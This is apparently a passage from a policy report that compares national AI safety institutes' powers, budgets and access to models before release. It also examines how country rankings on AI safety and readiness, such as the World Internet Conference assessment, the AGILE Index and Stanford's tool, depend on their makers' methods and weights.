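UK AISI has no powers comparable to those of the EU's AI Office. But the Office's powers cover models that companies place on the European market, so they don't include a general right to test every model before release. If a developer launches a model in America first, European officials may have to wait for access, as European customers do.

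Other parts of the Act are also not fully in place. Rost reports that 14 of the 27 member states had not named any national authority by the deadline, and that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, deferred key obligations. Neither problem directly affects tests of advanced models, because the national authorities mostly supervise particular uses of AI, such as software for screening job applicants, and the deferrals mainly concern those uses too. Those tests depend more on whether the AI Office has enough engineers to carry out an evaluation that a large company's lawyers will contest.

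### How the bodies compare

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI. The table lists this alongside the resources and powers of the other bodies.

| Body | Form and published resources | Basis for testing closed models before release | Network member |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (UK AISI) | Government directorate; about $80 million a year (2026), plus the new £120 million | Developers' consent | Yes |
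| United States (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Part of NIST; $10 million a year (2026) | Developers' consent, under White House influence | Yes |
| European Union (AI Office) | Part of the European Commission; more than 125 staff (2025) | Developers' consent; legal powers cover models on the EU market | Yes |
| France (INESIA) | Coalition of existing public bodies, formed in 2025 | Developers' consent | Yes |
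| Japan | Institute inside a public IT agency, launched in 2024 | Developers' consent | Yes |
| South Korea | Institute inside a state research institute, launched in 2024 | Developers' consent; the science ministry can investigate breaches of an AI law in force since January 2026 | Yes |
| Singapore | Institute at a university research centre founded with S$50 million (2022) | Developers' consent | Yes |
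| Canada | Institute working with existing research bodies; C$50 million over five years (2024) | Developers' consent | Yes |
| Australia | Institute inside the industry department; A$29.9 million (2025) | Developers' consent | Yes |
| India | Central hub with partner institutions, launched in 2025 | Developers' consent | No |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute (2025) | Developers' consent | Yes |

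The British total is an estimate based on ABC News's report that the American budget is about one-eighth as large. The Singaporean, Canadian and Australian governments announced their figures when they set up the bodies, so those figures are better evidence of planned spending than of current spending.

Developers have more reason to consent to testing by some governments than by others. OpenAI has strong reasons to cooperate with the US government and some reason to cooperate with the UK government, since UK AISI can offer it expert testing in return. It has much less reason to give a week of its engineers' time to a small, new institute. The institutes near the bottom of the table could therefore have excellent staff and still never get access to an unreleased American model.

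### Why the budgets and headcounts are hard to compare

Canada's C$50 million covers five years. That is C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million, which is less than America's $10 million. The British Treasury announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI without saying how many years it covers. UK AISI's present budget is roughly £60 million a year, so the new money would triple it if spent in one year, but raise it by half if spread over four.

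Budgets also cover different things. One institute may pay for its own computing while another uses a public supercomputer funded from a different budget. Some institutes give research grants to universities, and these grants increase the institute's budget but not its number of testers. Budgets can also include gifts in kind. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI, will get £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. The companies set the price of those credits, so the £200 million is what the lab would have paid as a customer, which is probably more than the gift costs the companies.

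Headcounts are also hard to compare. Only some of the EU AI Office's staff test models; others include lawyers, policy officials and people who promote AI in European industry. In a coalition such as France's INESIA, the testers are employees of the member organisations and may spend two days a week on the institute's work, or none. Salaries differ too, so the same money hires many more engineers in Bengaluru than in San Francisco.

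A more useful comparison would show how many models each body tested before release, what kind of access it had and how many weeks it had to test them. Few governments publish even the total number of models they have tested. UK AISI reports more than 30, but its total doesn't separate tests before release from later ones.

### China's dispersed arrangement

China has no single body like UK AISI. The closest in name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders launched in Paris in February 2025 and described as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government, and did not test models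 itself. It is a coalition of universities, government-backed research centres and groups under the industry ministry, and its listed address is at Tsinghua University.

Several organisations in this network do test models:

- **The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)** is a research body under the industry ministry that also works on technical standards.
- **Shanghai AI Laboratory** trains its own advanced models as well as running OpenCompass, which now covers hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo considers it perhaps the most technically capable tester in the country.
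- **The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI)**, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, concentrates on deciding which risks to test for, including catastrophic ones. It has produced its own benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench.

Among other things, they test whether a model produces content that the government considers harmful to China's image and whether it would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

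Triolo thinks that foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. China often governs important technologies, such as semiconductors, through overlapping organisations. By July 2026, Triolo saw China's testing network maturing into a potentially important counterpart for foreign institutes. Its coalition structure doesn't by itself rule it out as an AI safety institute, since Singer and colleagues point out that Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations.

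Other evidence favours a more sceptical view. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, left with the impression that Chinese regulators still care mainly about controlling information, and that leading developers treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules rather than a research priority. Triolo also acknowledges how little public evidence there is that Shanghai AI Laboratory can legally demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it might have to judge.

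UK AISI also lacks legal power, which weakens that objection. The more important differences are that UK AISI has tested companies' models before release and doesn't sell its own. Chinese testers can examine their country's many open-weight models as soon as they are released, but there is much less evidence that they get access before then.

The Chinese state, by contrast, already has considerable power over developers. Its regulators have set up security assessments for generative AI that focus mainly on content, but most of the technical skill is currently in the laboratories. If the government told the regulators to use the laboratories' tests for hacking or biological weapons, China could fairly quickly have a stronger system than Britain's. It is uncertain whether the government wants to do this. Graylin and colleagues offer impressions from one conference, where people had good reason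 to present Chinese safety work favourably, and Singer and colleagues were writing a year earlier.

China is not in the Network, so its testers have no part in writing the members' joint guidance. It has created a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding signatories include Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan but no major Western democracy. The organization focuses mostly on training and infrastructure rather than testing. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and some trainees could later test models for their own governments.

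### Countries without large AI developers

Most countries have neither a leading AI company nor a large institute, but they can start with Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI has made free for anyone to use. Several other national institutes and independent testers already use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, code that controls how the model attempts them, and code that marks the answers. Each part can be replaced separately, so a team can keep British code for running and marking a test but replace the English questions with its own. The labour ministry's four engineers could write 500 questions about unemployment benefit in their own language and put them to both candidate models within days. Without shared software, they might spend most of their six weeks building their own.

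Shared software also makes results easier to compare and check, because another team can rerun the same test. But an error in a popular marking tool could affect many countries at once. Someone also needs to maintain the code, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Inspect will need sustained British government support to become the industry standard. Because the code is public, other countries could carry on with it if that support ended.

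The Inspect software does not provide chips, secret test questions, experts on biological weapons or access to unreleased models. As Rost puts it, publishing the software spreads the capacity to evaluate models but not the authority to act on the results. A ministry that is buying a model can usually make up for this lack of authority by refusing to sign the contract, but it has no such leverage over a model that its citizens download themselves.

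Governments can also hire testers. Britain has encouraged private testing firms, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want its accreditation service to certify those that meet a high standard. A small country could buy a test from such a firm for less than it would spend on a permanent team. It would still need someone who knew what to ask for and could judge the quality of the report.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Among the African states for which it had data, only 26.8% showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Many countries do have teams that respond to computer security incidents. These teams may be the most practical place to start building AI safety capacity, since they already employ technical people and handle confidential reports.

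Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, an early-warning system, sets of test questions in more than 25 African languages, public education and a yearly forum at the African Union. They also want policy to put the rights of the people most exposed to harm first. The shortages they describe include technical skills, computing power and influence over international rules. Kenya's membership of the Network lets one African government take part in its work, but doesn't by itself provide engineers or chips.

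A single institute for the continent would save money because fifty governments wouldn't each need a secure laboratory, and one large customer would have a better chance of getting a developer's attention. But an institute that answered to those governments might struggle to stay independent. Some of the risks that Segun and colleagues describe come from governments themselves, such as police use of facial recognition in Uganda, which activists fear could be used to suppress dissent. The institute might find it harder to test a camera system that one of its members had bought than to test an American chatbot.

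The language tests are probably the best place to start, because they need little computing power and a foreign institute can't easily make them. A test for election disinformation in Kenya, for example, has to include the kinds of false claims that inflame ethnic tension there. The people who can write such a test are in Kenya, and they could start without anyone's permission by using Inspect and an open-weight model.

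## How are countries scored on AI safety?

Researchers score countries on AI safety mostly from public documents, such as laws, national strategies, institute websites and signed statements. The scores are a fairly good guide to which governments have started to organise work on AI safety, but a much weaker guide to whether a government could find a dangerous fault in a model, because a country can earn top marks for safety research without testing anything.

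The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published the most detailed assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), in November. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI, who co-led it, also led two indices in 2025. These were the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) and Zeng, Lu and colleagues' *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (2025), which covers AI governance in general. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, which concentrates on human rights. It announced the second edition in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

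| Instrument | Date | Countries | Result for each country | Top country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference assessment | November 2026 | 24 | A tier from S (highest) to D on each of 22 indicators | No ranking |
| Global Index for AI Safety | February 2025 | 40 | A score out of 100 | United States |
| AGILE Index | July 2025 | 40 | A score out of 100 | China |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, second edition | July 2026 | 135 | A score out of 100 | Norway |

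### From public documents to a tier

The World Internet Conference divides readiness for the risks of frontier AI into six dimensions: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. These contain 22 indicators, which are based on 130 yes-or-no questions. For each answer, the researchers recorded the publisher, title, date and web address of the evidence. To count, laws and institutions had to exist on 31 August 2026, and actions, such as investigations or published reports, had to fall between January 2024 and that date.

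The indicator for safety research capacity has six questions:

- Is there a national AI safety research institution or programme?
- Does the government have dedicated funding for safety research?
- Has it published a method or framework for assessing AI risks?
- Has the government or a national institution released a safety or risk report since 2024?
- Have the country's institutions published safety research since 2024?
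- Do they take part in international safety research or joint tests?

The researchers placed each country in the highest tier whose conditions it met, rather than adding up its answers.

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A national institution or programme, funding, a framework and an official report |
| A | A national institution or programme and an official report, plus either funding or a framework |
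| B | Any one of a national institution or programme, a framework or an official report |
| C | Published safety research or international cooperation |
| D | Nothing that meets the conditions above |

Suppose a university in the labour ministry's country publishes one paper on how chatbots mislead benefit claimants. The country is in Tier C. If the government then declares a national research programme, the country moves to Tier B. Adding a small grant fund doesn't change its tier. A thirty-page report on AI risks moves it to Tier A, and an official list of risk categories moves it to Tier S. The country can reach Tier S without testing a model, and the rules set no minimum for the size of the programme or the quality of the report.

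The United States' 11,829 safety articles in ETO's table would, on their own, earn the same Tier C as that one paper. This rule makes the indicator a poor guide to how much a country knows about AI safety, but there is a reasonable case for it. The indicator concerns a country's preparedness, and a government can't count on university researchers to be available when it needs a model tested. It does at least control a national programme that has money and a published method.

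The time window also hides recent decline. An institute that released one report in early 2024 and nothing afterwards still passes that question. The American centre, which has stopped publishing its research, would therefore keep any credit it earned before it stopped.

### What the 24 countries have in place

The World Internet Conference describes countries in Tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". It mostly reports shares of countries in words, but with only 24 countries, these are easy to convert into approximate numbers.

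| Indicator | Share in Tier S or A | Countries (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | About 16 |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds | About 16 |
| Safety research | Nearly half | About 11 |
| Red teaming and auditing | Fewer than 40% | At most 9 |
| Mutual recognition, disputes and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% | At most 7 |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter | About 6 |
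| Controls on deployment | About a fifth | About 5 |

Several of these figures don't measure what their labels suggest. The red-teaming figure counts results that companies publish about their own models. A country can therefore reach Tier A even if its government has never tested anything, as long as its large AI developers publish red-team results and tests of whole systems or agents.

For deployment controls, both of the top tiers require a regulator to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, which is a much harder requirement to meet than having a law. A country with good rules and no serious incidents therefore can't get above Tier B, so the low figure partly reflects how rarely regulators have needed, or been willing, to intervene.

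The mutual recognition figure is the easiest to misread. Mutual recognition is an agreement under which one country accepts test results or certificates issued in another. One of the indicator's six questions is whether the national accreditation body has signed an international arrangement of this kind, but only Tier S requires one. A country can reach Tier A through joint investigations, rulings against foreign AI providers, and a way to handle disputes or control market access. A country that had signed a recognition arrangement but done nothing else on the list would be in Tier D. So "fewer than 30%" doesn't mean that up to seven countries accept each other's AI tests. The World Internet Conference recommends that governments explore recognition of test results gradually, after they have exchanged methods and tested models together.

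The 13 high-income countries are better prepared overall than the eight upper-middle-income ones. Egypt, Ethiopia and India, which are poorer, are grouped together and are about as prepared overall as the upper-middle-income group, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. In a dimension with four indicators, the three-country group's percentages summarise just 12 tier ratings, four of them for India. India has its own AI safety institute and more than 2,000 safety papers in ETO's table, so the group's average probably doesn't describe India or Ethiopia very well.

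Part of the difference in scores between richer and poorer countries may also come from how much they publish, since richer governments tend to have more staff to maintain websites and publish reports. "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. An Ethiopian emergency team that dealt with an AI-related fraud but never wrote about it would get the same answer as a team that did nothing.

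The World Internet Conference says its sample is not "a judgment or ranking of any country's AI governance capacity", and it calculates no national totals. It publishes a chart of every country's letter tiers, with countries listed alphabetically within income groups. Converting the letters into points would produce a ranking that treats a missing accreditation agreement and a missing safety institute as equally serious, which is one good reason not to use the chart that way.

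### What counts as an institute, a law or a plan

A country's score often depends on how generously assessors read its documents. The *Global Index for AI Safety* lists national AI safety institutions in nine of its 40 countries. Argentina is included for its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, but the evidence is a government notice about new tools for fighting cybercrime. This suggests that the unit uses AI to catch criminals rather than checking whether AI is safe.

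Argentina ranks 13th in the index with 27.9 points, ahead of Italy and India, although it took part in none of the ten international statements and meetings that the index counts. Without credit for the unit, it would probably rank much lower, because institutions are one of the index's six pillars and Ireland, in 29th place, is only 5.5 points behind.

The count of international activities has a similar weakness. Russia's only tick is for the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Individual scientists and executives signed that statement, and we can learn very little about a government from one professor's signature.

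The World Internet Conference asks whether a country has a national AI safety institute "or equivalent specialist body". China's CnAISDA could plausibly qualify, although it does not test models itself.

Definitions of an AI safety law also vary. In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, 17 countries have laws, policies or technical frameworks on AI safety, but most of the laws deal mainly with cybersecurity and information security. The World Internet Conference excludes general cybersecurity rules and requires laws to address AI explicitly. The same country could therefore be counted as having an AI safety law in the first assessment but not in the second.

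For the AGILE Index, Zeng and colleagues gave a country 100 points if it had a national AI strategy and zero if it didn't. All 40 countries had one, so they all scored 100 on this indicator. A country also got 100 points for having a general AI law in force, and 50 for a published draft or a law that had passed but was not yet in force. South Korea got 50 because its law had passed but was not in force at the time.

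This approach helped China overtake the United States for first place, the index's most noticeable result. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to looser policy on AI legislation, including the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Yet their description of the scoring method still uses the United States as an example of a country that earns the full 100 points for a general AI law, which may be left over from the previous edition. The fall in the American score reflects a legal document, and it would have been just as large if government engineers had kept testing as many models as before.

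The same problem affects a more alarming finding in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, that every country lacks planning for existential risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Government planning makes up 60% of the score for this pillar, and the compilers marked it "absent" for all 40 countries. The other 40% comes from grades that a non-profit gave six companies in 2024 for their strategies on existential safety. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D+, while xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI each got an F.

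Those six companies belong to only three countries in the index, including Britain, which gets credit for Google DeepMind although the company's owner is American. The other 37 countries have no company grade. The company grades are also out of date, because the Future of Life Institute has since published a newer assessment, its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

It is plausible that no government had a proper strategy for existential risk in early 2025. Even Britain is rated "absent", although its institute was set up partly to study how humanity might lose control of AI. That rating is defensible because a research programme is not a strategy, but it means the pillar gives the same rating to a government that has hired people to work on the problem and one that has never discussed it.

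### Saudi Arabia's 8.3%

Saudi Arabia came 11th in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. According to Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety*, the country contributed 8.3% of all AI safety research published worldwide. That share would put it ahead of Germany, which ranks third in the world in ETO's table with 5%.

The index defines the figure differently, as the share of a country's own AI papers that are about safety. Saudi Arabia's share is 8.3%, which ranks second, between Singapore (9.1%) and the United Arab Emirates (7.7%). The index counts 217 Saudi safety papers, so the country must have about 2,600 AI papers in total.

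The index's national counts add up to 33,105 safety papers for all 40 countries, and Saudi Arabia's 217 are about 0.7% of that. The 8.3% share in the press report was nearly 13 times too high. It would have required about 2,750 papers, far more than Germany's 1,816 in the same index. It is unclear from the article whether the outlet made the mistake or the Saudi authorities, who had been celebrating the result in Paris, did.

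The correct figure still shows that safety has an unusually large place in a small research community, but it depends on what the compilers counted. They searched DBLP, a database of computer science papers, using keywords and the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1. Their categories include privacy and data security, most of which ETO leaves out. The compilers also found slightly more papers from China (9,521) than from the United States (9,319), whereas ETO puts the United States well ahead.

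### Documents and working capacity

The Global Index on Responsible AI has the best figures on how often governments act on their published policies. The Global Center on AI Governance hired 135 local experts, one for each country, and asked them to look separately for policies and for signs that governments were carrying them out. They found these signs in 55% of cases where a policy was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. There, 78% of the policies were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

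Local experts can find evidence, especially in local languages, that a team searching from abroad would miss. But each country has only one expert, so differences in how strict the experts are could look like differences between governments. The evidence also stops at September 2025, ten months before publication.

The share of a country's AI rules that are binding is useful for judging what its government could force a company to do, but it is little help in judging whether government staff would know what to look for when testing a model. Britain's institute tests advanced models without any legal power over developers. A small country could copy the EU's AI Act into its own law and still have nobody able to carry out an evaluation.

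The index was also designed to measure something other than the capacity to research and test AI safety, as its ranking shows. Norway is first and Ireland third, while the *Global Index for AI Safety* ranks them 28th and 29th out of 40. The Kyrgyz Republic scores 51.6, ahead of South Korea, Singapore and China. Nigeria, the top African country, scores slightly higher than Singapore, which has an AI safety institute. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*, Nigeria was recognized for its work on AI literacy and children's rights. That work matters to Nigerians, but it would not help a government test whether a model can write a computer virus.

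The World Internet Conference asks for more evidence of action than the two 2025 indices do. Countries generally do worse where its assessors ask for more than paperwork. Only about six reach Tier A for incident reporting, which requires an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a public record of at least one incident that officials received or handled. About 16 reach the top tiers for setting standards, where documents and a committee membership are enough. Laws are an exception. More than half of the countries reach the top tiers for them, even though these require at least an investigation or formal meeting about a particular AI product.

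Even these questions leave out most of the factors that determine whether a government can test advanced models. The World Internet Conference asks whether a governance budget is public, so governments that publish budgets of $1 million and $80 million both get a "yes". None of the 130 questions covers how many engineers an institute employs, how much computing power it has, or how often developers have let it test a model before release.

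Zeng and colleagues built the AGILE Index's "effectiveness" pillar from measures such as public attitudes to AI, the proportion of women among AI researchers, open models and datasets, and numbers of papers. A country loses points if its people distrust AI companies with their personal data, even if that distrust is well founded. Where data were missing, the team estimated them from earlier trends or the country's scores on related measures.

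Agreement between the three instruments that Zeng helped to lead would also be weak confirmation of their ratings, since overlapping teams made the instruments. Zeng's own institute, Beijing-AISI, develops safety tests that could improve China's rating. The newest assessment had wider input. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led it, and more than 50 experts discussed its framework at a meeting in March, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The assessment's published rules also let critics challenge individual decisions, such as placing a country with a recognition agreement in Tier D.

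Measuring capacity directly would require something like the proficiency tests that medical laboratories take, in which an organiser sends each laboratory the same sample and compares its answer with the known result. An organiser could plant several faults in an open-weight model, then give every AI safety institute that same model and six weeks to find them. A small institute with four good engineers might do better than a reader of its government's paperwork would expect.

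## How much do national rankings depend on their makers' choices?

National rankings depend heavily on their makers' choices, except for a few countries at the very top and bottom. India, for example, is third in Stanford University's latest AI ranking and 27th in the latest one from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Both rankings come from composite indices, which rescale, weight and combine many indicators into a single score.

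### How a composite index works

Indicators come in different units, such as papers, people and points, so the makers first put them on a common scale. The usual formula is:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is a country's raw figure, and min and max are the lowest and highest figures among the countries in the index. The country with the lowest figure gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. The makers then choose weights that add up to 1, multiply each rescaled indicator by its weight, and sum the results.

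The three countries in this example are invented.

| Invented country | Population | Safety papers a year | Government testers | Legal powers (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 210 million | 2,100 | 80 | 2 |
| Medium | 45 million | 900 | 100 | 4 |
| Small | 2 million | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The medium country's 900 papers become (900 − 100) / (2,100 − 100) = 0.4. Its testers become 1 and its legal powers 0.25. If the makers care most about law, they might give legal powers 60% of the weight and the other two indicators 20% each. The medium country would then score 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.43. The next table compares this with two alternatives. The first gives research the 60% instead. The second keeps that weighting but divides papers and testers by population before rescaling them.

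| Invented country | Law 60% | Research 60% | Research 60%, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.35 (3rd) | 0.75 (1st) | 0.00 (3rd) |
| Medium | 0.43 (2nd) | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.24 (2nd) |
| Small | 0.60 (1st) | 0.20 (3rd) | 1.00 (1st) |

Swapping two weights reverses the order, and dividing by population reverses it again, even though each country's testers and laws stay the same. The small country ends up with a perfect score despite having only 20 testers. Per-person figures are useful for judging how much effort a country makes for its size, but an advanced model is no easier to test in a small country than in a large one.

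Rankings also depend on which countries are included. Suppose research gets 60% of the weight, with no adjustment for population, and a fourth country is added with 20,100 papers and middling figures for everything else. The large country's score drops from 0.75 to 0.21 and the medium country's from 0.49 to 0.27. The medium country now ranks above the large one, even though neither country's own figures have changed.

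Stanford's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) shows how adjusting for population can change a ranking. It ranked 36 countries for 2023, first by total AI activity and then by activity per person. The United States came first by total activity with 70.06 points out of 100, and China came second with 40.17. Luxembourg came first per person with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29.

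### Why India is both third and 27th

The two indices measure different things. Stanford's tool measures "AI vibrancy", the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. Its main ranking uses totals for many indicators, which helps a country as large as India. For 2023, India came first in citations of AI conference papers, and second in both AI projects on the software site GitHub and social media posts about AI.

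The consultancy Oxford Insights uses its Government AI Readiness Index to assess how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) gave India 96 out of 100 for policy capacity, but only 59 for resilience and 55 for the development and spread of AI.

Neither index is a good guide to AI safety capacity. In the 2024 edition of Stanford's index, "responsible AI" made up less than 6% of the total weight, and its indicators were all counts of papers submitted to academic conferences.

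Both makers have also changed their methods. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), the current Stanford edition, has data up to 2024 and uses fewer indicators. The number fell from 42 to 23, according to *Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, a page on the exam-preparation site AffairsCloud. The 2024 edition ranked Britain third and India fourth for 2023. The new edition ranks them sixth and seventh for the same year, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. India's 2024 rank of third is one place above the rank Stanford first published for 2023, though the article compares it with the revised rank of seventh and describes the change as a sharp jump.

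Oxford Insights changed both the question and the framework for its 2025 government AI readiness index. It then replaced the December 2025 report because some scores and ranks were wrong. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported China in sixth place, South Korea in eighth and the Philippines in 49th. In the corrected edition of January 2026, China is eighth, South Korea is fifth and the Philippines is 43rd.

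Governments still present such changes as achievements. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Rises 14 Places in the Global AI Ranking* credits years of digital reform for Ukraine's rise to 40th (41st in the corrected edition). Cambodia's telecommunications ministry called the country's 27-place rise "remarkable progress", according to AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026). A comparison between two different indices is poor evidence that either country improved, though both may well have.

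### Small gaps between scores

Stanford's scores for 2024 drop steeply at first and then bunch together. The last five in this table come from AffairsCloud.

| Rank | Country | Score | Lead over the next country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 78.60 | 41.65 |
| 2 | China | 36.95 | 15.36 |
| 3 | India | 21.59 | 4.35 |
| 4 | South Korea | 17.24 | 0.60 |
| 5 | United Kingdom | 16.64 | 0.21 |
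| 6 | Singapore | 16.43 | 0.06 |
| 7 | Spain | 16.37 | 0.31 |
| 8 | United Arab Emirates | 16.06 | 0.02 |
| 9 | Japan | 16.04 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Canada | 15.56 | – |

A modest change in weights would not move the United States from first place, but even small changes in weights or scores could reorder the countries from fifth to ninth. In the 2024 edition, education had 5.7% of the weight, so ten more points for education would have added 0.57 to a country's total, enough to lift Japan from ninth to sixth in the current table. The education indicators covered only AI degree programmes taught in English, so Japanese universities could have gained those points by switching their programmes to English. Fattorini and colleagues themselves warn that slight changes in weighting can significantly affect ranks outside the top few.

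Oxford's scores are also close together. Less than eight points separate India (66.55) from Türkiye (58.91), which ranks 26 places lower, in 53rd, according to The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*.

Oxford publishes scores for its six pillars, so readers can try other weights. A simple average of the six would move Denmark from 11th to fifth and China from eighth to 12th. Leaving out public sector adoption and averaging the other five would put China third. China scores 49 on that pillar, compared with 93 for the United States. But Iida and colleagues say that outsiders have limited information about Chinese government initiatives and little access to data on deployment, and that China's overall position "likely understates its true capabilities". Much of China's rank therefore depends on whether its officials use little AI or outsiders lack evidence of their use.

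### Testing a ranking with random weights

Researchers can check how much a ranking depends on its weights by changing them many times, a form of sensitivity analysis. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* for the 2023 Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company. The index scored 62 countries on seven dimensions. Research had the largest weight (26%), followed by commercial ventures (24%), while government strategy had only 4%.

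The researchers repeatedly drew random weights, recalculated every score, and recorded how often each country outscored each of the others. They reranked the countries by these head-to-head results. The United States and China stayed first and second. Britain fell from fourth to seventh, South Korea rose from sixth to fourth, and Israel and Switzerland dropped out of the top ten.

However, completely random weights rest on an assumption few people share, that a government strategy document could matter more than all of a country's AI research. In a second test, the researchers kept Tortoise's order of importance and varied only the sizes of the weights. Britain stayed fourth. South Korea fell to ninth, so its rank ranged from fourth to ninth across the two tests.

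Moving just one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea swap places, and few people could explain why infrastructure should get 11% rather than 12%.

### Overlapping indicators and missing data

An index can count the same strength twice if two of its indicators mostly measure the same thing. In the Tortoise data, research had a correlation of 0.86 with commercial ventures and 0.85 with development, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall exactly together. Research, the dimension with the largest weight, also overlapped most with other dimensions.

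Campello and colleagues tried an averaging method that gives less credit for overlapping strengths. With Tortoise's weights and a mild correction, Canada and South Korea swapped places, as did Israel and Germany. A stronger correction also moved South Korea above Britain and brought India into the top ten.

It isn't obvious that an index should make this correction. Good research and successful companies often go together, but a country may reasonably want credit for having both. A few countries that do very well at both can also produce a high correlation, even if the two are only loosely related elsewhere.

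The makers must also decide how to handle missing data. Stanford fills each gap with the median of the countries that have data, so a country with missing figures looks average on those indicators whether it is excellent or terrible. In 2023, Saudi Arabia had data for only 57% of the indicators and Russia for 55%. Both were below Stanford's usual threshold, but the team included them because of their strategic importance.

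The data has larger gaps for some countries than for others. Stanford took several indicators of skills and hiring from LinkedIn, and in 2023 most of these covered 69% of the countries. Engineers without a LinkedIn profile don't add to their country's talent score. The data on large general-purpose models came mostly from English-language sources, so the team gave those indicators less weight. This reduces the effect of bad data, but it also means some weights reflect how easy something is to measure rather than how important it is.

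*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) normally fills gaps in its data using figures from similar countries. Treating missing figures as zero would usually be worse, since it penalizes countries for poor statistics. In a test that used zeros instead, most ranks changed little, but Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by at least ten places.

### Who makes the rankings

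The makers' own views affect rankings most directly through the weights they choose, and other experts could defend quite different ones. At Stanford, four senior team members each allocated weights, and the team used the medians. The core team of the Global Index on Responsible AI did a similar exercise for its first edition. The second edition builds on that exercise, giving 60% of the weight to government policy, 30% to general conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% to the work of civil society groups.

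Makers may also have reasons to favour some countries. In July 2026, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, hosted by Fudan University in Shanghai, published an index of 40 countries that placed the United States first and China second. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) says that China's central government and the Shanghai government back the centre. The index covers capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, and China scored highest for inclusiveness. The article doesn't give the weights of these four areas, so readers can't tell how much the inclusiveness score helped China.

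Stanford's tool deserves the same suspicion, because it comes from an American university and ranks the United States first, using data from American companies such as LinkedIn and GitHub. In 2024, the steering committee of the project behind it included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Oxford Insights advises many of the governments it ranks.

The rankings show no simple pattern of national favouritism. The Fudan-hosted centre placed a rival of China first, but a year earlier the Beijing-led AGILE Index had put China first. Tortoise's weights favoured Britain more than random weights did. However, the South African think tank behind the Global Index on Responsible AI ranks South Africa 77th, although other reasonable methods would have put it as high as 48th.

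For judging a ranking, its makers' openness is a better guide than their nationality. Stanford publishes its data and lets users change the weights, so a Chinese researcher who considers the default weights unfair can check how much they affect the ranking.

### National scores and individual models

Even a perfect national ranking would not show the labour ministry which model to use, because companies in the same country differ widely. The Future of Life Institute found such differences in its Summer 2026 index of nine AI developers.

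| Company | Home country | Grade | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (American owner) | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

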